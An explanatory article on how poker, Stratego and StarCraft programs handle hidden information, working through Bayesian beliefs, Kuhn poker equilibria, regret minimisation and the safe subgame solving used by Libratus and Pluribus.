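# How game-playing AI infers hidden cards, pieces and units

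## Hidden information and how it can be inferred

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. Poker, the board game Stratego and the video game StarCraft are games of imperfect information, in which each player must act without knowing some of what the opponent knows. The *hidden state* is the part of the game that a player cannot see, which is the opponent's cards in poker, the types of the opponent's pieces in Stratego, and the units out of sight in StarCraft.

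Computer programs have beaten very strong human players at all three games, using quite different methods to deal with the hidden state. Some compute an explicit probability for every hand the opponent could hold. Some use a separate neural network trained to guess the hidden pieces. Others are little more than a network that takes a record of what the player has seen and outputs a move, with no component dedicated to estimating the hidden state. Such a network may have learned to estimate it anyway, or it may play well without doing so. To find out which, one must first define exactly what an estimate of the hidden state is and what goes into it.

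### The three games

"Heads-up" poker has two players, and "no-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards from a standard 52-card deck, and a round of betting follows. Five public cards then appear face up in three stages (three cards, then one, then one), with another round of betting after each stage. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand and the chips already in the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A player who faces no bet can check (pass without betting). If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot.

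Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), but the hidden part is far smaller. A pack of 52 cards contains 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 different two-card hands, so a list of 1,326 probabilities, one for each hand, completely describes what an opponent might hold.

Stratego has simple rules and a vast hidden state. Two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board, so the opponent sees where every piece stands but not what it is. Each army has one Marshal (rank 10), one General (9), two Colonels (8), three Majors (7), four Captains (6), four Lieutenants (5), four Sergeants (4), five Miners (3), eight Scouts (2), one Spy, six Bombs and one Flag. The players take turns moving one piece, usually by a single square, though a Scout can move any distance in a straight line.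 Bombs and the Flag never move. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the types and the lower rank leaves the board, or both pieces leave if their ranks are equal. But the Spy defeats the Marshal if the Spy attacks first, and Bombs destroy every attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

Those 40 pieces can be arranged in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways, which agrees with the figure of over 10^33 in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66, which is the figure for both armies together. Either way, there are too many arrangements to list a separate probability for each.

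In StarCraft, both players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies at the same time, without taking turns. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and the rest is hidden by what players call the fog of war. This hidden information keeps changing, whereas a poker player's private cards stay the same until the end of the hand and a Stratego piece never changes its type. A StarCraft player who scouts an enemy base in the fourth minute knows only what was there at that time, but can send another scout to learn more.

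### Information sets, policies and beliefs

An *information set* is the set of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. In hold'em, a player who has just been dealt two cards cannot tell which two of the other 50 the opponent holds, which leaves 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possibilities. The number falls to 1,081 after the first three public cards and to 990 after the fifth.

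A *policy* (or strategy) is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for every information set. The rule must be the same throughout an information set because a player cannot choose one action against a pair of aces and another against a pair of twos when the two situations look the same. It must allow probabilities because opponents can exploit a predictable player. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always plays rock loses as soon as the opponent notices. In poker, if a player bets only with good cards, the opponent will fold to every bet. A fixed best move in each position is good enough in two-player games like chess, where the players take turns and everything is visible, but Perolat and colleagues point out that this approach is unsound when information is hidden.

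An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as heads-up poker or Stratego, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that a player with a perfectly unexploitable policy would win at least half the time over the long run, and that its win rate would fall to half only against an equally perfect opponent. However, an equilibrium policy is not guaranteed to win as much as possible from a weak player.

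*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. It is the difference between the value of the game and the policy's average result against the opponent's best reply. Programs usually approach a low-exploitability policy through *self-play*, which means training on games against themselves. Each version learns to exploit the mistakes of the previous one, though naive self-play can cycle between strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

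A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given what the player has observed and an assumed policy for the opponent. The last part of that definition may look like a technicality, but the mathematics makes it unavoidable. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, define the reach probability of a situation as the chance that play arrives there, and split it into three factors: the probability of the necessary cards or other chance events, the probability that the player would have made their own moves, and the probability that the opponent would have made theirs. The belief in a particular situation is its reach probability divided by the total for the whole information set. Now, a player who remembers the game so far made the same moves, with the same probabilities, in every situation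 within the information set. That factor is therefore the same everywhere and cancels. What remains is

belief in h = chance(h) × opponent(h) / (sum of the same product over every situation in the information set),

where chance(h) is the probability that chance produced situation h, and opponent(h) is the probability that the opponent would have acted as observed if h were the true situation. This is Bayes' rule. The rules of the game supply the chance factor. Nothing in the rules supplies the opponent's factor, so it has to come from somewhere else.

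Poker players call this kind of distribution a *range*, the probability of each private hand that a player could hold at a given point in play. Moravčík and colleagues define it similarly, as a distribution that can be computed at any point in the betting from the player's policy. The player doing the calculating also has a range, which is roughly what a well-informed opponent would believe about that player's hand. It matters because the opponent's next action depends on it.

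### Deduction and behavioural inference

A game-playing AI can learn about a hidden state in two ways. *Deduction* eliminates states that are inconsistent with the rules and the revealed facts, and it is valid whatever the opponent's policy. *Behavioural inference* changes the probabilities of the remaining states based on how the opponent chose to act.

A hold'em player with no ace knows that 6 of the opponent's 1,225 possible hands are pairs of aces. A player with one ace knows that only 3 are. This is deduction, and it holds against any opponent. If the opponent then makes a very large bet, the player may suspect aces after all, which is behavioural inference. The same distinction applies in StarCraft. Many unit types require a particular building, so a player who sees such a unit can deduce that the opponent has had that building at some point. An undefended expansion may suggest, without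 proving it, that the opponent has spent resources on something else.

If a Stratego player sets up their 40 pieces at random, each piece has a 1/40 (2.5%) chance of being the Marshal at the start of the game.

Because the piece moves, it cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, which removes 7 of the 40 candidates. Exactly one of the other 33 is the Marshal, so the probability that this piece is the Marshal rises to 1/33, about 3%.

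Now the piece marches up to a General whose identity is already known. Only a Marshal can attack a General and survive, so the approach looks threatening. How threatening depends on who else would do it. Assume that a Marshal in this position would approach half the time, and that each other movable piece would do so 2% of the time. Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations:

- the piece is the Marshal and approaches: 1/33 × 0.50 = 0.0152
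- the piece is something else and approaches: 32/33 × 0.02 = 0.0194

The belief that it is the Marshal is 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0194), or about 44%, up from 3% before the move. If the opponent is a bluffer whose lesser pieces approach 10% of the time, the second line becomes 32/33 × 0.10 = 0.0970, and the belief drops to about 14%. Changing only the assumption about the opponent's habits may therefore change whether the General should run.

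The first two steps, like the third, rest on assumptions about how the opponent plays. We can deduce from a move only that the piece is not a Bomb or the Flag. The figure of 1/33 also assumes that the opponent is as likely to move the Marshal as any other movable piece. If the opponent doesn't move the Marshal for the first fifty moves, 1/33 is far too high. The 1/40 at the start assumes that the opponent places pieces at random, which no competent player does. Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, almost always puts its Flag on the back row and often surrounds it with Bombs. If an opponent always puts the Flag on the back row and is equally likely to choose any square there, a back-row piece is the Flag with probability 1/10, four times the probability under random placement, and a front-row piece is never the Flag.

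Wrong assumptions of this sort can do damage. Sokota and colleagues trained a version of their own Stratego program on games that began from uniformly random setups. Its progress flattened out. They attribute this partly to the weakness of random setups and partly to the bad assumptions that such training led the network to make about its opponents' pieces. (This was a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

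Human experts also misjudge hidden pieces. In one game that Perolat and colleagues describe, DeepNash used an unrevealed piece to chase a human opponent's Colonel. DeepNash had already lost its General, so its only remaining piece that could capture a Colonel was the Marshal. The human concluded that the pursuer was probably the Marshal and tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy, but it was a Scout, and the human lost the Spy. The human had correctly deduced which piece could capture the Colonel, but wrongly assumed that DeepNash would not chase a Colonel with a weaker piece. In another game that Perolat and colleagues describe, the human made the opposite mistake, taking the Marshal's advance for a bluff and losing a Colonel in an attempt to capture it.

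So a belief that assigns probabilities to hidden states always depends on an assumed policy for the opponent, even if the assumption is only that the opponent acts the same way whatever the hidden state is. Without such an assumption, deduction can still list the states that remain possible.

The assumed policy can come from past games against the same opponent, if there are any. Without them, the problem is circular, because a clever opponent adapts. If players usually run from a piece that is 44% likely to be the Marshal, the opponent gains by bluffing more than 2% of the time, which makes the 44% wrong. Moravčík and colleagues describe this circularity in poker, where the right decision depends on what the opponent's actions reveal about their cards, and that depends on what the opponent thinks one's own actions have revealed. Sokota and colleagues add that the value of a decision also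 depends on what the players would have done in situations that did not come up. The Stratego bluffing rates above were invented because nobody can compute the correct ones by hand, although this is possible for a small enough game.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to a three-card pack and works out every optimal policy. The cards are usually called Jack, Queen and King, with the King highest. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player may check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player may also check, or may bet one chip, which the first player then folds to or calls. If both players check, or one calls a bet, they show their cards and the higher card wins. The six possible deals and five possible betting sequences give thirty possible plays.

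Most of the decisions are easy. Nobody should call a bet with the Jack, which cannot win, or fold the King, which cannot lose. The second player should bet a King after a check. A first player with the Queen may as well check, because a bet would drive out the Jack and get a call only from the King. For a similar reason the second player checks a Queen when offered the chance. Five real choices are left:

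- how often the first player opens with a bet on the Jack, which is a bluff
- how often the first player opens with a bet on the King
- how often the first player calls with the Queen, having checked and then faced a bet
- how often the second player bluffs with the Jack after a check
- how often the second player calls with the Queen when facing an opening bet

In the last of these, the second player holds the Queen and the first player has just bet. The second player can deduce that the first holds either the Jack or the King, which were equally likely from the deal. Calling wins two chips against the Jack (the opponent's ante and bet) and loses two against the King. If the second player believes the card is the Jack with probability *q*, calling therefore earns 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2 chips on average. Folding loses the one-chip ante, so the two choices are equal when 4*q* − 2 = −1,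 or *q* = 1/4.

In equilibrium the first player keeps the second player's belief at exactly this point. If the first player bets the Jack with probability *a* and the King with probability *g*, Bayes' rule gives *q* = *a* / (*a* + *g*), which is 1/4 when *g* = 3*a*. The first player therefore bets the King three times as often as the Jack, as Kuhn found. The second player would always call if bluffs were more frequent relative to King bets, and always fold if they were less frequent. Any two probabilities in this ratio work, such as betting the King every time and the Jack a third of the time, or the King 30% of the time and the Jack 10%.

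So the second player, holding a Queen and facing a bet, believes there is a 25% chance that the first player has a Jack and a 75% chance of a King. This belief doesn't help the second player decide what to do, because calling and folding both lose one chip on average.

It still matters a great deal how often this player calls. The right rate comes from the other side of the table, from the first player's decision whether to bluff with the Jack. Let *c* be the rate at which the second player calls with the Queen. A first player with the Jack faces a Queen or a King with equal chance. If the first player checks, the ante is lost whatever happens, for a result of −1. If the first player bluffs, a King always calls and costs two chips, while a Queen calls with probability *c* (−2) and folds otherwise (+1). The average is

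½ × (−2) + ½ × [−2*c* + (1 − *c*)] = −½ − (3/2)*c*.

Setting this equal to −1 gives *c* = 1/3. At that rate bluffing and checking are equally good for the first player, who then has no reason to bluff more or to stop. The same kind of balance fixes the other two choices. The second player bluffs with the Jack one third of the time, which puts the first player with the Queen at a belief of 1/4 in turn. The first player with the Queen calls at a rate of 1/3 plus the rate at which they open with a bet on the Jack. Play on both sides is then optimal, and the first player loses one chip every eighteen hands on average. (A Jack loses 1 chip, a Queen loses 1/3 and a King wins 7/6; the mean of the three is −1/18.)

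What happens if the second player calls at some other rate? Against a first player who sticks to equilibrium, nothing happens. Against one who notices, the price is high. The magazine Plus works through a similar three-card game and finds that the best answer to too many calls is never to bluff, and the best answer to too few is always to bluff. In Kuhn's game, with everything else about the second player's policy unchanged, the figures are these:

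| How often the second player calls with the Queen | First player's best reply | First player's average result per hand | Second player's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always bet the Jack, never open with the King | +1/9 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 of the time | Any equilibrium policy | −1/18 | 0 |
| Always | Never bet the Jack, always open with the King | +1/18 | 1/9 |

A correct belief need not determine the action. All three versions of the second player could have the same belief, 1/4, which would be correct against an equilibrium opponent. Yet one version is unbeatable, while the other two lose money to any attentive opponent.

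The table also shows again how much a belief depends on the assumed policy. A bet means the first player certainly holds the Jack if that player always opens with a bet when holding the Jack and never when holding the King, and certainly holds the King if the policy is the reverse. For an observer holding the same card, the same bet can therefore put the probability of a Jack at 1, 1/4 or 0, depending on the policy assumed.

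A lookup table with the number 1/3 in the right row plays this decision perfectly. The process that found the 1/3 had to account for how often each card bets, but the finished table contains no estimate of the opponent's card and performs no Bayesian calculation. Good play in a game of hidden information is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the player represents what is hidden.

### Moves that the assumed policy never makes

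In Kuhn's game, the first player can choose never to bet the King, but must then never bet the Jack either, and so always checks. Kuhn lists this among the optimal policies, and it loses no more than the others.

Now suppose the second player holds the Queen, assumes that the first player follows this policy, and sees a bet. To find the probability that the first player holds the Jack, Bayes' rule divides the probability of a bet with the Jack by the total probability of a bet. Both are zero, so the result is undefined. The second player can still deduce that the card is a Jack or a King, but the assumed policy doesn't determine how likely each one is.

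A policy's response to a move can matter even if the move is never made, because the response can be what keeps the opponent from making it. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, separate the "reached" parts of a policy from the "non-reached" ones, and remark that the non-reached parts are unimportant in the sense that play never uses them. That is true as long as both players keep to their policies. But the second player must call an opening bet with the Queen exactly 1/3 of the time, even though the first player never makes that bet. At a lower calling rate, the first player would start betting the Jack, and at a higher rate, the King. An opening bet with the King earns (2 + *c*)/2 on average, where *c* is the calling rate, and a check earns 7/6, so the bet is better as soon as *c* exceeds 1/3.

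Equilibrium does not constrain every unreached choice this tightly. In Szafron and colleagues' family of equilibria for their three-player, four-card game, the first player never opens with a bet, so the third player's response to such a bet is always an unreached choice. With the second-highest card, the third player may call at any rate from 0 to 1 if the second player has called, but the rate must stay within certain bounds if the second player has folded.

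David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed *sequential equilibrium*, an established way in game theory to handle beliefs in these situations. A sequential equilibrium consists of a pair of policies and a belief at every information set, including those that play never reaches. Every action must be a best choice given the belief at that point. The beliefs must also be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives for policies that make every possible move with some positive probability, as those policies approach the equilibrium policies.

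If the first player who always checks occasionally bets by mistake, say once in a thousand times with a King and once in three thousand with a Jack, then every information set has a positive probability. Bayes' rule applies, and the belief in a Jack after a bet is 1/4. It stays at 1/4 as the mistakes become rarer, so the limit is 1/4. If the mistakes are equally common with both cards, the limit is 1/2, and other mistake rates can give any number from 0 to 1. The condition about limits therefore doesn't determine the belief here. The condition about best choices does, because the second player is willing to call a third of the time only if calling and folding are equally good, which requires a belief of exactly 1/4. This belief is chosen because it makes the second player's policy a best choice, and not from evidence about the first player's behaviour, since by assumption there is none.

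This problem arises only from the opponent's moves. A player who has strayed from their own policy can still form a belief, because their own move probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule. Kovařík and colleagues note that some earlier definitions nevertheless worked only for information sets with a non-zero reach probability, which made it hard to reason about what would happen if one player changed policy. Their method for computing values that are valid everywhere is again to add a little noise to the players' ranges and take the limit.

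Programs based on neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero because, as Perolat and colleagues explain, the function that usually turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities gives every action at least some chance. This avoids division by zero, but the difficulty remains. If the assumed policy makes a strange move with probability 0.003 when a piece is the Marshal and 0.001 when it is a Scout, Bayes' rule will triple the odds that the piece is the Marshal rather than a Scout. For a piece that was equally likely to be the Marshal or any one of the eight Scouts, those odds go from 1:8 to 3:8. The calculation is correct, but both inputs may be just training errors. A human opponent who makes the same move probably has a reason for it, and the ratio of two small errors contains no information about that reason.

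## Libratus and Pluribus: a probability for every possible hand

A few lines of algebra give the right calling rate in Kuhn poker, but in no-limit hold'em a computer has to find such rates by trial and error, for a vast number of decisions at once. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two programs that did this well enough to beat professionals. Libratus won at heads-up no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus won at the six-player game in 2019.

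Both programs start with a policy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the *blueprint*. During a hand, both programs replace parts of the blueprint with a more detailed policy. The blueprint itself contains no estimate of anyone's cards, and the programs use explicit ranges only once they start replacing it.

### The blueprint

No-limit hold'em is too large to solve, so the blueprint is the solution to a smaller game, called an *abstraction*, which allows only some bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus's abstraction keeps every hand distinct in the first two betting rounds. In the third round it sorts 55 million combinations of private and public cards into 2.5 million buckets, and in the fourth it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. The blueprint plays every hand in a bucket the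 same way, so it may not distinguish a king-high flush from a queen-high flush.

The program then solves the abstraction using *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a form of self-play that begins with random moves. For every information set I and action a, it stores a running total R(I, a), the regret for not having taken that action more often. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates what every available action would have earned. It can do this because in self-play it knows every player's policy (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

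Let σ(I, a) be the current probability of action a, and v(I, a) what that action would have earned. The average result is

v(I) = sum over all actions a of σ(I, a) × v(I, a).

Each regret changes by the difference between the action's result and the average:

new R(I, a) = old R(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I).

The next policy makes each action's probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero:

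next σ(I, a) = max(R(I, a), 0) / (sum over all actions b of max(R(I, b), 0)).

If no regret is positive, all actions get the same probability.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces an opening bet. The regrets for calling and folding both start at zero, so the player calls half the time. If the first simulated opponent has the King, calling earns −2 and folding earns −1, for an average of −1.5. The regret for calling becomes −0.5 and the regret for folding becomes +0.5, so the next policy always folds. If the next opponent has the Jack, calling would earn +2, but the average is now −1 because the player always folds. The regret for calling rises by 3 to 2.5, the regret for folding stays at 0.5, and the player now calls with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6.

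The policy can keep swinging like this for a long time, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the policies converges to an equilibrium.

No step of this calculation produces a belief. Each bet from a Jack raises the regret for calling by 3 relative to folding, and each bet from a King lowers it by 1. The two actions therefore stay level if the simulated opponent bets three Kings for every Jack, which is the equilibrium ratio, and the one at which Bayes' rule gives a belief of 1/4 in the Jack. The opponent's habits affect the regrets through how often each card turns up behind a bet. (Versions of the method that go through the whole game, instead of sampling hands, weight each hidden situation by chance(h) × opponent(h). That is the numerator of Bayes' rule, without the division.)

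The finished blueprint is a large table that gives a probability for each action, given the program's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. These probabilities therefore take into account everything the opponent does in the abstraction, but the table has no entry for what the opponent probably holds.

These tables took very different amounts of computing to produce. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* reports that computing Libratus's policy in advance took millions of core hours and terabytes of memory. Computing the one for Pluribus took eight days on a single 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 in cloud computing.

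### Updating a range

The blueprint covers every seat at the table, so it also gives the probability that an opponent who followed it would take a given action with a given hand. This probability is the likelihood term in Bayes' rule.

*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how Pluribus estimates which cards each player holds. The program keeps a range, meaning a probability for every possible hand, for each player, including itself. The ranges use only what an outside observer could see, which is the betting and the public cards. At the deal, each of the 1,326 possible hands has probability 1/1,326. Pluribus updates the ranges at the end of each betting round. For every action a player took, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the assumed policy would take that action with that hand, then divides by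 the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The assumed policy is the blueprint until Pluribus computes a more detailed policy, and after that it is the most recent one computed.

The table below follows one player who raises, faces another raise, and raises again. The hand counts are exact, but the raising rates are invented.

| Hand | Number of hands | At the deal | Chance of raising | After the raise | Chance of raising again | After the second raise |
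|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of tens or higher | 30 | 2.3% | 90% | 11.5% | 80% | 57.3% |
| Lower pair | 48 | 3.6% | 40% | 8.2% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Two different ranks, both ten or higher | 160 | 12.1% | 50% | 34.0% | 15% | 31.8% |
| Anything else | 1,088 | 82.1% | 10% | 46.3% | 2% | 5.8% |

For the high pairs, the first update is 30 × 0.90 = 27. The other rows give 19.2, 80 and 108.8, for a total of 235, so the probability of a high pair is 27/235, or 11.5%. Weak hands are still the largest group after one raise because there are so many of them. After the second raise, high pairs are more likely than all other hands combined.

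The public cards also change the range, because the player can't be holding any of them. The first three eliminate 150 of the 1,326 hands with certainty. Inferences from the raises are only as accurate as the assumed rates. If this player raises with 30% of the weak hands, not the assumed 10%, high pairs make up 6% of the range after the first raise, about half the figure in the table.

### A policy for every hand the program could hold

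Pluribus keeps a range for itself because its opponents respond to every hand it might have, so its policy has to cover all of them. In Kuhn poker, how often a player should bluff with the Jack depended on how often that player bet the King. Brown and Sandholm make the general point in the Libratus paper that the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to take it. When either program recomputes its policy in the middle of a hand, it does so for every pair of cards it could hold at that point. It chooses its action using the part for its actual cards, and needs the rest to update its own range after it acts.

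### The coin-toss game

With ranges for both players, a program can solve the rest of the hand in more detail than the blueprint does. The obvious method is to deal hands in the proportions the ranges give and solve what remains as a separate game. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe* subgame solving, because the opponent may not have followed the assumed policy.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows the danger with a very small two-player game in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal chance, and only the first player sees it. The first player can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed Heads and costs $0.50 if it landed Tails. Otherwise the first player plays, and the second player guesses how the coin landed. A correct guess costs the first player $1, and a wrong one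 earns the first player $1. The second player can also forfeit, which gives the first player $1 and is never a good idea.

The second player should guess Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75% of the time. Playing then earns the first player $0.50 on average with Heads and loses $0.50 on average with Tails. Selling gives the same results, so the first player cannot average more than zero. If the sale prices are swapped, so that selling earns money with Tails and loses it with Heads, the guessing stage stays the same but the best rule becomes 75% Heads and 25% Tails. The right way to guess depends on what the first player could have earned by selling, even though that option is gone by the time the second player guesses.

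Suppose that in the blueprint the first player plays 3/4 of the time with Heads and 1/2 of the time with Tails. When the first player plays, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.50), or 60%, that the coin is Heads. Unsafe solving treats this probability as fixed, so the second player guesses Heads every time. A first player who notices will sell every Heads for $0.50 and play every Tails for $1, winning $0.75 on average. The blueprint's strategy for the second player was poor (Heads half the time, Tails a quarter, forfeit a quarter), but it would have lost an average of only $0.50 against the best reply, so solving the subgame made the second player worse off.

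A more accurate belief would not help. If the first player follows an equilibrium strategy and ever chooses to play, they play equally often with heads and tails, so the correct belief is 50% for each side. Every guess then has the same expected result, so a solver that considers only the guessing stage may still return "always Heads".

*Safe* subgame solving lets the first player, who knows how the coin landed, leave the subgame before the guess and take a fixed payment. The payment is $0 with Heads and $0.50 with Tails, which is what the first player could have earned from that point against the second player's blueprint. The solver also starts from an even chance of Heads and Tails instead of 60 to 40, because the method no longer relies on an assumption about when the first player chooses to play.

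The second player can always hold the first player to these payments by sticking to the blueprint, so any solution of the modified game must do at least as well. Neither side of the coin may therefore earn more in the subgame than its payment. If *h* and *t* are the chances of guessing Heads and Tails, playing earns 1 − 2*h* with Heads and 1 − 2*t* with Tails. The limits are

1 − 2*h* ≤ 0 and 1 − 2*t* ≤ 0.50,

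which means that *h* must be at least 1/2 and *t* at least 1/4. Always guessing Heads leaves *t* at zero, so it fails.

The blueprint itself satisfies these limits, even with its pointless forfeits, so they only prevent the policy from getting worse. An earlier refinement called Maxmargin looks for the largest improvement against both Heads and Tails at once, which leads it to guess Heads 5/8 of the time. Brown and Sandholm's own refinement takes into account what the first player could have earned by selling. Against the blueprint, a first player who plays with Heads earns $0 when selling would have earned $0.50, and so has already given up $0.50. The second player can therefore let Heads earn up to $0.50 more in the subgame and concentrate on Tails.

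The game is worth zero to both players at equilibrium, so the last column of this table is also the second player's exploitability in dollars:

| Second player's method | Guesses Heads | Guesses Tails | First player's best average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (forfeits otherwise) | 1/2 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Safe solving with Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | $0.375 |
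| The same, allowing for the sale | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Safe solving with equilibrium payments | 1/4 | 3/4 | $0 |

The last row uses the amounts that playing would earn at equilibrium, $0.50 with Heads and −$0.50 with Tails. With these payments, only the optimal policy satisfies the limits.

In hold'em, each hand that the opponent could hold takes the place of a side of the coin, and each has its own limit. The solver deals the opponent a random hand and deals the program a hand from the program's own range. The opponent's range drops out of the calculation, and a list of values takes its place, one for each hand. (DeepStack, a heads-up program from the same period, relies on such a list throughout the game.)

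### How Libratus re-solved

Nobody knows the equilibrium payments in hold'em, but a rough blueprint can estimate them well. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing any cards. In a shortened form of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm computed that the second player wins about 37 mbb per hand in perfect play. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of that game estimated those winnings at 35 mbb, even though the first-player policy it produced loses 112 mbb per hand to its best reply. Brown and Sandholm also prove that if every payment is within some amount Δ of the correct value, safe solving produces a policy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available in those subgames. Libratus uses such estimates, which usually produce a better policy but remove the guarantee of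 never doing worse than the blueprint.

Libratus also makes the allowance for earlier mistakes. An unsuited seven and two is widely considered the worst starting hand in heads-up hold'em, and a good player folds it at once. Libratus can let this hand do slightly better late in the game, as long as folding it at the start would still have been better, and can defend more strongly against the hands that a sensible opponent would have kept. This is a cautious form of behavioural inference, because it uses the fact that the opponent did not fold but limits how much an opponent who does hold seven-two can gain.

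Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on three shortened games that were small enough to compute exploitability exactly:

| Exploitability, in mbb per hand | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving produced the least exploitable strategy of any method in the small game, but in the large game its strategy was almost ten times as exploitable as the unchanged blueprint. Improving the blueprint didn't prevent this. As Brown and Sandholm sorted the large game's hands into more buckets, the blueprint's exploitability fell from 284 to 165 to 41, while that of unsafe solving went from 66 to 38 to 397.

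During play, Libratus normally follows its blueprint through the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, or earlier if no more betting is possible, it computes a new policy that treats every hand separately. The first computation uses an unsafe method, which relies on the ranges that the blueprint implies, because this method needs less stored information and usually works well in practice. All later computations use a safe method.

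An opponent can also bet an amount outside the abstraction. Older programs rounded it to the nearest size in the abstraction. In the last two rounds, Libratus instead adds the exact bet to the game and solves again, setting each hand's payment to what that hand could have earned with the best action in the abstraction. The opponent should then gain nothing by choosing an unusual size. In a small test game, this method reduced exploitability to 119 mbb per hand, compared with 1,465 for rounding. Libratus still rounds in the first two rounds, where its abstraction includes many bet sizes. Each night during the 2017 match, it computed responses to up to three of the first-round bet sizes its opponents had used most.

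Re-solving accounts for much of Libratus's strength. Using the blueprint alone, Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, a statistical tie, but with re-solving it won by 63 ± 28.

### How Pluribus limited the risk

With six players, most of the theory no longer applies. Counterfactual regret minimisation is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and even a player who followed an equilibrium strategy could still lose, because the others might be following different equilibria and the combined strategies might not form one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed instead to beat strong humans consistently.

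Pluribus uses unsafe solving throughout. It assumes that each opponent has followed the policy Pluribus would have used in that position, so an opponent's range is the set of hands Pluribus might hold after betting the same way. It never adjusts this assumption to the person it is playing, even after thousands of hands. Brown and Sandholm say they chose the unsafe method because careful versions of it tend to beat safe methods when the two play each other, and because it is about four times faster. It is faster because it can ignore hands with zero probability, and there are many of these in six-player poker, where good players fold most hands immediately.

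Pluribus reduces the risk from wrong assumptions about opponents' play in two ways. It always solves from the start of the current betting round, even if several players have already acted. It also keeps its own past actions fixed for the hand it actually holds, but lets the solver change everything the opponents may have done during the round. A wrong assumption therefore becomes fixed only when the round ends and Pluribus updates the ranges.

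The other feature is how Pluribus handles future play. It often cannot calculate to the end of a hand, so it stops early and estimates what each position is worth. Assuming a single policy for everyone from there on would repeat the mistake of unsafe solving, but about future play instead of past play. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent is certain to choose each option a third of the time, always playing rock looks as good as anything else, but a real opponent would switch to paper. Pluribus therefore lets every remaining player choose among four policies at each stopping point: the blueprint, or versions of it that are five times more inclined to fold, to call or to raise. A policy that works only against the blueprint then does badly in the calculation. Brown, Sandholm and Amos had introduced this idea for two players and proved that it leads to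 an equilibrium if the opponent has enough policies to choose from, but there is no such proof for four policies and six players.

Pluribus calculates a new strategy in every betting round after the first. If an opponent bets an amount that the calculation didn't include, Pluribus adds that bet to the calculation and repeats it from the start of the round. In the first round, it usually follows the blueprint and treats an unfamiliar raise as a nearby size in the abstraction. It calculates a new response in that round only if the raise differs by more than $100 (one big blind) from every size in the abstraction and no more than four players remain.

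### The matches against professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They shared a prize pool of $200,000, most of which depended on their results. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the players and used the same deals for both, but swapped the human's cards with Libratus's for one of them.

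Libratus beat each of the four players and won by 147 mbb per hand overall. Brown and colleagues report an error of ±77, which matches a 95% interval. The p-value was 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent. They weren't quite independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters.

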